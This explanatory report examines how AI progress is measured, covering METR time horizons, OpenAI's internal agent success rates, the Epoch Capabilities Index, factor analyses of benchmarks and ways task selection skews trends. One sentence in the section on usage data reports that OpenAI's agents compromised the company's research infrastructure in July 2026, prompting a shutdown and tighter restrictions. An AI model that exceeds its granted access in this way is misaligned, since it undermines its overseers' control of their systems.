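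Researchers' choices about what to delegate could bias the result in either direction. They may keep the work they expect agents to fail at, which would make agents look more capable than they are across the whole job. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning was only a tiny part of what agents produced. But researchers may also give agents harder assignments as they improve, and two assignments of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Success would then rise more slowly than ability.

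The two sides also define success differently. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, while a researcher may forget a detail and supply it halfway through. If OpenAI counts that message as an intervention, the agent fails even though it did nothing wrong. Naam adjusts upward for ambiguous requests to account for such cases, and he reports that the uncertainty in this adjustment does not change his main conclusions.

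### Slow growth at 80%, fast growth on long tasks

The claim of slow growth can be true even though OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months. A rough calculation fits the kind of curve METR uses through the two published success rates for each month, treating the task-length bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
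|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In October, doubling the length of a task from 2.8 hours lowered the natural logarithm of the odds of success from −0.16 to −0.62, a slope of 0.46 per doubling. The 50% horizon was therefore about a third of a doubling below 2.8 hours, at 2 hours 13 minutes. An 80% success rate corresponds to a logarithm of 1.39, so the task length must be halved about three more times, to 16 minutes. The slope in March was steeper, at 0.69, so the 80% horizon was only two halvings below the 50% horizon.

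On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the roughly four months implied by Naam's conversion from the ECI. The 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. The gains on long tasks flattened the curve, which put the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon.

The 80% values are much less reliable than the 50% values because they lie far below the range of the two bands. Rounding the published rates to whole percentages is enough to move the October value anywhere between about 12 and 21 minutes. Naam worked from OpenAI's fuller charts, which include shorter tasks, and adjusted the result, so the match with his 16 minutes may be partly a coincidence. Still, the calculation shows that the 80% horizon can stay nearly flat while performance on long tasks improves rapidly.

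Failures that no model could avoid may explain some of the slow growth. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent that succeeds on 80% of the possible requests succeeds on only 72% overall. The October curve is at 80% for 16-minute tasks and 72% for 32-minute tasks, so this assumption doubles the estimated 80% horizon. These failures still matter to employers, so Naam's figure is useful for judging how far staff can leave agents unsupervised. But it is weak evidence that the agents' underlying ability is growing slowly, especially over four months in which the mix of tasks was changing.

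### Weaknesses of workplace records

Most of these records come from the companies that build the models, and outsiders cannot examine the sessions behind them. The companies also choose the definitions. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The same report showed how often agents needed help with tasks of less than a day. Anthropic reports that the share of its research work that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, and that this measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The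 measure cannot be compared with OpenAI's success rate on delegated tasks. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment of the company, which limited outside review.

The mix of tasks changes as agents improve, and OpenAI has no fixed set of assignments for every model. A fixed battery would show whether results improved because the agents got better or because people got better at delegating, but it would lose the realism that makes workplace records attractive. A company could partly solve this problem by keeping a sample of old assignments and running each new model on them. It would need to preserve the surrounding code and data, and keep the old solutions out of the training data.

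Real-work data also arrive late and cover a short period. OpenAI's monthly success rates begin in January 2026, so they cannot show whether progress sped up in 2024, as the ECI suggests. The September report stopped at July, and November's breakdown by kind of work covered less than three months. A benchmark can score a model on the day of its release, while staff need time to learn what the model can do.

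Another problem with measuring use is that it can change without any change in ability. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. EconoTimes notes that the increase could reflect more activity, a move to more expensive models, or changes in the models' behaviour and harnesses. Use can also fall for unrelated reasons. After OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used in training and restored it with tighter restrictions. The computing power going to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts, dropped sharply while staff adapted, even though the models were no less capable.

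Staff also value agents for reasons that a success rate does not measure. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. Infobae reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024. These answers are hypothetical, and METR's first trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge the benefit of AI. But an agent that fails at half its tasks can still be worth having if failures are quick to spot and trying again takes little effort.

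Even OpenAI returns to benchmarks to measure what its research produces. TechRadar reports that the company's internal version of the ECI, which includes some of its own tests, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's version has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its own version than on the original, so the faster rate may come from the choice of tests.

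## Whether one number can summarise many abilities

The ECI gives each model a single capability score, which makes sense only if models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the others. One number can then summarise ability in, for example, mathematics, programming and map reading with little loss. If strength in one subject does not predict strength in another, the average does not measure any ability the subjects share.

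Benchmarks on different subjects rank AI models more similarly than one might expect. Epoch AI compared model rankings across pairs of benchmarks, using the models tested on both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

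### Components and factors

Statisticians can describe this kind of agreement with principal components. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If k tests vary by the same amount and every pair correlates at r, the first component captures (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. That share is one-twelfth, or 8%, for 12 uncorrelated tests and 81% for 12 tests that correlate at 0.79.

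A common factor is a hidden quantity that researchers assume influences every test, which would explain why the scores agree. Each score is then the factor multiplied by the test's loading (its sensitivity to the factor), plus a remainder specific to that test. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Unlike a principal component, which also includes some of the remainders, a common factor accounts only for what the tests share.

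A strong common factor would justify a single index because one score per model would reproduce most of that model's test results. The choice of tests would also matter less, since any broad selection would measure the same factor and the effects specific to each test would largely cancel out. Psychologists have long made this argument for intelligence tests, and Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test.

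### How strong the common factor is

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight results. Epoch AI filled in each missing score using the five most similar cases. The first principal component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it works much like a plain average.

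Epoch AI then compared the components with those from a same-sized table of random numbers, a check called parallel analysis. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The second component had positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights on tests of video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title.

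Two other studies found a stronger common factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations of recent models (each a model at one reasoning setting), all scored on the same 12 benchmarks. The first component captured 79% of the variation, close to the 81% that the formula above gives for these benchmarks' average correlation of 0.79. Both studies took their scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so neither independently confirms the other. Epoch AI's figure may be lower because it used a wider range of tests or because its table has gaps.

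The number of smaller factors is less certain. In earlier work reviewed by Zhu, one team found three factors in 27 tasks and another found eight in 44 benchmarks. The count depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors to keep.

Zhu also tested whether the smaller factors are useful by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps, including GDPval, the plain average of the other tests accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The average did better than the three factors when Zhu used prediction methods built from decision trees, but those methods fitted worse overall. For models like these, a single index captures most of the differences and probably misses a little.

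### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

If abilities are correlated, a model's answers to a few questions should be enough to predict its results on many tasks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They repeatedly set aside ten models and treated them as new. After 16 answers from a new model, their method predicted its accuracy on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error below 7 percentage points. After 128 answers, the error was below 6 points.

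Their method gives each model a general ability that counts for every question and three further abilities that count to differing degrees. The chance of a correct answer depends on the weighted total of these abilities minus the question's difficulty, through the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. The method also uses the answers so far to choose the next question that should most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions. By also favouring questions that need little computation, Krumdick and colleagues cut the text the models had to process from 141,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 22,000 for the same 7-point error.

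General ability alone predicted fairly well in these data, but the version that included the other three abilities predicted better.

Krumdick and colleagues had already fitted their method to the other 55 models' answers on all 112 tasks, so the tasks were new only to the ten models under test. They therefore showed that a new model tends to resemble existing ones, but not that 16 questions can predict performance on a kind of task no model has tried. Their main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, though a preliminary check suggested that the results hold for them too. An error of 6 or 7 points is small compared with the full range of models' scores, but too large to distinguish leading models whose scores are close.

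### Why people and models do not fit on one axis

A single scale does not work when it has to cover people as well as AI models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human results to the ECI's data and found that most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions. Many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI.

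In the ECI's equation, greater capability means a higher expected score on every benchmark, because every slope is positive. If people beat a model on ARC-AGI but the model beats them on GPQA, no choice of capabilities, difficulties and slopes can reproduce both results, because each would have to be more capable than the other. To place people on a one-axis version of the index, the lab had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

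Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they gave ten models three tests that psychologists use to examine reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did better on the versions of the tests that people found easier. For the other eight models, the pattern of difficulty was either unrelated to the human one or the reverse of it. The human sample was small, at about ten people per test.

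One of the three tests, a set of picture puzzles called Raven's matrices, correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as a sign that standard benchmarks miss abstract visual reasoning. But with ten models, the 95% interval around 0.09 would run from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be substantial. The three tests combined correlated with the standard benchmarks at 0.86.

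These results are a reason not to draw a "human level" line on the ECI chart, because the line's position would depend on which tests people took. The ECI can still be used to compare models with each other.

### A model with four axes

In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a solution that gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a positive loading for each ability. To find an expected score, the lab multiplies each ability by its loading, adds the results, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and uses the S-shaped curve to convert the answer into a score. The curve starts at the score that guessing would earn, such as 25% on a test with four options per question.

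Because the equation adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried an equation in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not reach a stable answer.

The lab named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
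| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP | Above every human group |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA | Unknown, because no leading model has taken the main tests |

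The models' lead in science probably reflects broad recall more than research skill. On WMDP's chemistry questions, for example, people with a relevant doctorate scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

The lab compared the versions by measuring how well each predicted scores left out of the fitting. Four axes beat one by about 1,000 points, with a margin of error of 33. But the comparison includes the human results and the benchmarks that people find easy. A single axis cannot fit these, so some of the gain must come from them, and the figure does not show how much four axes would add if only models took the tests.

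The four-axis model also needs more data than exists. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fit such sparse data equally well, and separate runs of the calculation at first produced different axes.

The lab added two assumptions to narrow the choice. The first is that some human groups are at least as good as others at everything, so an expert is never worse than a skilled generalist, and a committee is never worse than its members. The second is that each release in a model family probably improves on the last, with larger expected gains after longer gaps. All the runs produced the same four axes only when the lab used both assumptions.

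The second assumption is a problem for measuring the pace of progress. In the four-axis model, unlike in the ECI, the position of a new release with few scores depends partly on the expectation that it will be better than its predecessor.

Even then, four of the ten runs reached a second solution. It had the same axes and fitted the scores equally well, but it placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. Leading models have probably passed average people on Fluid Intelligence in the majority solution, but not in the other. The evidence that one axis is too few is therefore much stronger than the evidence for these four axes or for the exact position of any model or human group on them.

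### Measuring a profile of abilities

Researchers can also decide in advance which abilities to measure, instead of extracting them from existing scores. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of factor analyses. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to a total AGI score.

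| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but the gains were uneven. Mathematics, reasoning and hearing accounted for 19 of the 30 extra points, while three abilities did not improve. Neither model earned any points for storing new information, defined as the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

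The profile of scores is more informative than the total, which depends on how the scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain and compares several ways of averaging. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero because both score zero on memory storage. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing a system with a sample of people on each of ten faculties. Researchers could then check whether the system beats the human median on all ten without calculating a total.

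*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises Hendrycks and colleagues' definition for its precise human standard and long-tested theory, but points out that it leaves open whether success in response to a prompt is enough. The definition also specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, and lets assessors use the best tests available. This protects it from saturation, but two assessors could give the same model different scores, which is a problem for trend lines.

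Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measure what each question demands before looking at how models answer it. They describe levels from 0 to 5 and above on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

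A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the scales, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues plotted success against the level of demand and derived an ability level on each scale. A model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Under the four-axis equation, its strong third ability might have compensated.

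These ability levels do not depend on which other models are in the data, whereas adding models to a factor analysis can change the factors for all of them. This independence is useful for tracking change, and METR's time horizons have it too. The demand ratings also predicted success on individual questions better than methods without interpretable scales, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

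The profiles showed that different changes to a model improve different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds improved most in models that work through a problem step by step. A single score would not distinguish between these two kinds of improvement.

The choice of scales remains a matter of judgement. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed unhelpful concepts for AI, yet these make up 20% of the AGI score. Without them, GPT-4 would score 27.5% and GPT-5 62.5%, widening the gap from 30 points to 35.

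### Why a common factor may not last

Benchmark data come mostly from models whose developers trained them on similar material and tried to improve them at everything customers want. A common factor found in these data may not predict the scores of a model trained for a narrower purpose. Decathletes, for example, tend to be good at all ten events or mediocre at all ten, because they practise every event. A study of decathletes alone would find a strong common factor, but that factor would not predict the results of an athlete who trained only for sprints.

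Epoch AI considers two explanations for the common factor in such data. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves performance everywhere. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers happen to improve them all at once. The scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI sees the Claudiness component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. If the contingent explanation is right, the factor will weaken when developers start to specialise, and the ECI may understate the abilities of models built for one purpose.

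Model size may also help explain why scores on different tests are correlated. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor in scores from a public leaderboard appeared to be a proxy for model size. By Zhu's account, the average correlation between the tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of size. Developers seldom publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu removed the effect of release date instead. The first factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample is small enough that the true drop could be zero. In both studies the scores were still correlated after the adjustment, so size and release date explain only part of the correlation.

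Differences in release date can create a common factor even when models released together show none. Suppose two 2023 models score 20 and 30 in mathematics and 30 and 20 in coding, while two 2025 models score 70 and 80 in mathematics and 80 and 70 in coding. Across all four models, the correlation between the subjects is 0.92, but within each year the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding. An index would therefore not help a buyer choose between the two 2025 models. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, which tend to be higher for benchmarks where the models tested were released over many years.

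### Correlation and the speed of progress

A high correlation also does not mean that abilities improve at the same speed. Suppose four successive models score 10, 40, 55 and 60 on one test and 10, 12, 20 and 60 on another. The rank correlation is a perfect 1 because both tests put the models in the same order, but progress slows on the first test and speeds up on the second.

Factor analysis usually starts by removing such differences. Zhu, for instance, rescaled every benchmark to the same average and spread, so a test on which models gained 60 points looks like one on which they gained six. The strength of the common factor therefore cannot show whether the ECI's yearly rate holds for any particular ability.

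Epoch AI's separate indexes for fields such as mathematics do not settle this either, because its method puts them all on the same scale as the general index. If a model scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, it does as well at mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. The indexes can therefore show which models are unusually good at mathematics for their overall level, but not whether models as a group are improving faster in mathematics than in software. That comparison needs a unit that does not come from the models' own scores, such as the time people take to complete a task, which METR uses.

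## How the choice of tasks changes the trend

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares the speed of AI progress between fields, using human working time as the measure. It estimates time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, from science questions to self-driving cars. All the trends point upwards, but their speeds differ so much that a battery weighted towards one field would show a very different trend from one weighted towards another.

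### Horizons in different fields

METR ran almost no new experiments for this comparison. It looked for benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and where it could estimate how long the tasks take people. When it had results for individual tasks, or for groups of easy, medium and hard tasks, it fitted a horizon and a slope for each model, much as in the original study. When it had only an overall percentage, it could not estimate both, so it assumed a slope of about 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce that percentage.

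| Field | Benchmarks | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics, programming | GPQA Diamond, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Records of Tesla's driving software | Estimated from time between driver interventions | About 20 months |
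| Answering questions about videos | Video-MME | No meaningful horizon | None |

METR reported a median doubling time of about four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months, although the text of the post gives 20 months for self-driving. Computer use was behind the other fields but not falling further behind. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, a gap that takes nearly two years to close at four months per doubling.

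Differences in growth rate have much larger effects over time. Horizons on Mock AIME doubled about every three months. At that rate, a horizon grows 256-fold in two years, compared with about 2.3-fold if it doubles every 20 months.

The self-driving trend may describe Tesla better than the field. METR used Tesla's data because Waymo, which METR thinks is probably far ahead, does not publish the necessary data. The Tesla records come from drivers, who may switch on the software only in conditions they know it can handle.

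The human times are also rough. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 problems from MATH and solved 24 of them. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, he assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for the three difficulty levels, based on how long similar problems took him when he was preparing for job interviews.

The assumed slope can also distort the measured speed of progress. Suppose a model's score on tasks of one length rises from 50% to 80%, which multiplies its odds of success by four. That implies a fivefold increase in the horizon (2.3 doublings) if the slope is 0.6, but only slightly more than a twofold increase (about 1.2 doublings) if the slope is 1.2. METR tested the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, where the actual slope is much steeper than 0.6, and found that it made progress look too fast.

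The length of a video is a poor measure of the work needed to answer a question about it, since a viewer can skip to the relevant part. Using it as the measure of task length can produce a misleadingly long horizon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes. METR also ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, another benchmark, which marks the footage needed for each answer. Doubling the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the true effect could be zero. METR therefore reported no horizon for video.

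The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that AISI's newest results on these tasks were above the earlier trend. It also put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. At the first rate, task length grows to about 2.8 times its starting value in a year, and at the second, to about seven times. The slower estimate is also older, so the difference does not show that models improve more slowly at cybersecurity than at other software work.

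These comparisons still cover few kinds of work. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of its benchmarks test. It also thinks researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress within months. If so, even a comparison across many fields would include too many where AI is improving quickly.

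### Errors in level and errors in speed

The rule for choosing a battery's tasks can change the level of a trend line, its slope, or both. As with errors in METR's human times, a constant error in level doesn't affect the doubling time. But if models improve faster on the chosen tasks than on other work, the doubling time is wrong and the error in level grows every year.

Suppose horizons double every four months on tasks that a program can score and every eight months on tasks that need a human judge. If the two horizons start equal, the first will be eight times as long as the second after two years and 64 times as long after four. A battery containing only program-scored tasks would not show this gap.

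Automatic scoring could well affect the slope of the trend. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can easily check each attempt, and those tasks are also convenient for benchmarks. METR therefore expects benchmark tasks to be easier for models than real work, even without contamination. In 2025 it did not know whether the gap was a constant factor or whether models were improving faster on benchmark tasks. Naam likewise criticizes automatic scoring for favoring clear-cut tasks.

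The "messiness" analysis by Kwa and colleagues seems to support a constant factor, because success rose about as quickly on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. But a program scored all of these tasks, so the analysis cannot show whether progress is slower on work that no program can score. OpenAI's records of its own research show rapid gains on long assignments, but the records do not follow a fixed set of tasks.

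### The cost of timing people

Human completion times become more expensive to collect as tasks get longer. If six people attempt a 32-hour task at $80 an hour and three succeed, the three usable times cost more than $15,000. For a one-minute task, they cost $8. This gives designers a reason to include few long tasks and to estimate their human times instead of measuring them, even though long tasks are most important for measuring the strongest models.

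METR's calculation treats the time each task takes a human as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to account for uncertainty in these times due to the small number of attempts, the failed attempts, and the tasks with only estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. These results come from a blog post, and AI tools wrote most of its code, but the code is public.

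METR may have assigned stronger engineers to harder tasks, which could bias the slope. If the people on the longest tasks worked twice as fast as the people on the shortest, the recorded length of the longest tasks would be half what it should be. The horizons of the newest models would then be too short relative to those of older ones, and METR would have underestimated the speed of progress by one doubling over the whole period. ErnestScribbler could not test this without data on which people did which tasks, and has asked METR for it.

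### Secret tasks and public tasks

Publishing tasks lets outsiders look for mistakes, but it also lets developers train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* examines the descriptions of the HCAST tasks that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours. Most involve either machine-learning engineering or "capture the flag", where the model has to break into a system to find hidden text. A developer could generate similar practice problems or buy them from data companies such as Scale and Mercor.

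The article notes that OpenAI openly works on these skills for its Codex models, which it has commercial reasons to do. It does not accuse developers of training to improve their position on METR's chart. Training for either reason could affect the trend similarly, because the battery tests some of the skills developers prioritize. Horizons would rise faster on these tasks than on other work of the same length, even if no model had seen a test question.

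LiveCodeBench avoids contamination by continually adding new problems, but its difficulty can change from one version to the next. METR used the version with problems from November 2024 to May 2025. It warns that its time estimates may be wrong if recent versions contain more problems from Codeforces, a site whose problems are much harder.

Missing results can distort the start of a trend line too. The earliest model in the LiveCodeBench data is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model. METR thinks Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the same family, would plausibly have scored much higher. If the line starts too low, progress appears faster than it was.

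### Tasks chosen because current models fail

Designers want a new benchmark to distinguish between current models and leave room for future ones, so they often remove questions that existing models answer correctly. This can make a newer model appear better than an equally capable older one.

Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions for a benchmark correctly. The designers remove the 600 that A answered correctly, so A scores 0% on the remaining 400. If B answers 100 of those 400 correctly, it scores 25%. Had the designers filtered with B instead, B would have scored 0% and A 25%. If B came out later than A, a trend line would show a 25-point gain, even though the two models did equally well on the full set. Designers can reduce this error by filtering with several models and leaving those models out of the trend. Comparisons between later models avoid the error,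 but the false gain appears just after the benchmark's release, when there may be no other results to compare it with.

Filtering also tends to remove easy questions and leave a narrower range of difficulty. Scores on a filtered test can stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply as models reach that range, even if their ability improves steadily.

METR selects tasks partly by what models may soon be able to do, which could make scores on its tasks unusually responsive to near-term improvements. A random sample of long jobs would include more work that models will not manage for years. But every current model would score zero on many of those tasks, so they would be little help in comparing models.

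### Puzzles that people find easy

The ARC-AGI benchmarks filter tasks more deliberately, as their designers look for puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge but that are difficult for AI. When the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmarks, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its interactive puzzles, while the best model scored about 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness.

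Claude Opus 4.6, the model that scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. The two results are compatible because the designers chose the tasks for different purposes. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether any puzzles remain that are easy for people and hard for AI, while METR's tasks measure how much skilled technical work models can do. Neither result would be a good estimate of performance on an average human task.

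Adding many ARC-style puzzles to METR's suite would lower the horizons of models that fail them. It would also make the time a task takes people a worse predictor of its difficulty for models, because models would fail some tasks that take people minutes and complete others that take hours. METR listed ARC-AGI as a candidate for future horizon measurements but cautioned that puzzles built to be harder for AI than for people may not represent economically valuable work.

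Trends on such puzzles can still show whether a known weakness persists. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a benchmark does not necessarily stay hard for years just because models fail nearly every task at release. But the speed of that rise is a poor guide to general progress, because the designers chose puzzles on which models were furthest behind people.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR changed its tasks again on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models on abilities that could help speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite, TH2, includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original. METR still measures difficulty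 by how long a task takes people, but the times for the added long tasks are estimates.

METR now puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Newsroom America gives four months for the original chart, but that figure fits only the chart's more recent part. Growth is therefore only slightly faster than in that recent part, and the more demanding tasks did not reveal an obvious slowdown.

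The estimated task lengths are still a reason for caution. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon doubles about 3.3 times in a year. If METR measured the lengths of the tasks at the start of that year correctly but overestimated their lengths at the end by a factor of two, one of those doublings would be due to the error, and the true doubling time would be about 5.1 months.

When a suite adds longer tasks, it also needs new checks that the time humans take on a task predicts how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian recommended publishing diagnostic plots of this relationship alongside horizons, especially for such suites. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on such diagnostics and a section of robustness checks. They also report a separate index, MCI, which has its own statistical model.

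The update's judgement tests cover work that automatic scoring leaves out. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results support the criticism that gains on checkable tasks do not carry over fully to tasks that need judgement. To design a useful evaluation, a researcher must decide what is worth measuring and how a test could mislead, and there is no answer key to check those decisions against. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's move towards creative tasks. He was not surprised that models fell short on them and thought much more work was needed.

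The judgement results do not yet show how fast models are improving. If no design is useful, a scale that counts useful designs scores every model at zero, even if some designs were much closer to being useful than others. The standard may also be hard for people to meet, so interpreting the result fully would require knowing how often experienced researchers' designs pass the same assessment. The philosophy test includes a human comparison, but only at one date, so it does not show whether the gap is closing.

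### One year on four measures

The table compares the measures over the period from about August 2025 to September 2026. Two of them have no suitable reading near the end of that period, so their latest readings are from earlier in 2026.

| Measure | Starting value | Latest value in the comparison | Changes that affect the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 150, GPT-5, August 2025 | 167, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Benchmarks and results in the index change between editions |
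| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, best score at launch, July 2025 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 50 original problems replaced by a corrected set of 43 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 9.9%, GPT-5, August 2025 | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Same benchmark, but different models and amounts of computation |
| METR's 50% horizon | 3 hours 34 minutes, GPT-5, August 2025 | At least 16 hours, Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | Same suite, but METR corrected its calculation between the readings |

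Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in FrontierMath, which Epoch AI also produces. The ARC Prize Foundation verified both ARC-AGI-2 scores. METR's reading ends early because its suite at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR also lacks the capacity to test every new model.

All four measures show large improvements, and changes in the tasks are unlikely to account for them. The most serious change was to FrontierMath, where Epoch AI later corrected errors in 42% of all problems. The best model originally scored about 5% on Tier 4, or two or three of the 50 problems. If the same share of Tier 4 was faulty (21 problems), and every fault had prevented the model from getting a correct answer, its score should have been at most 48%. Even under this extreme assumption, the later score would be about 50 points higher.

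The speeds are harder to compare. The ECI rose by 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run estimate of 14. At Naam's rate of five ECI points per doubling of the 80% horizon, 17 points equal 3.4 doublings, or one every 3.8 months.

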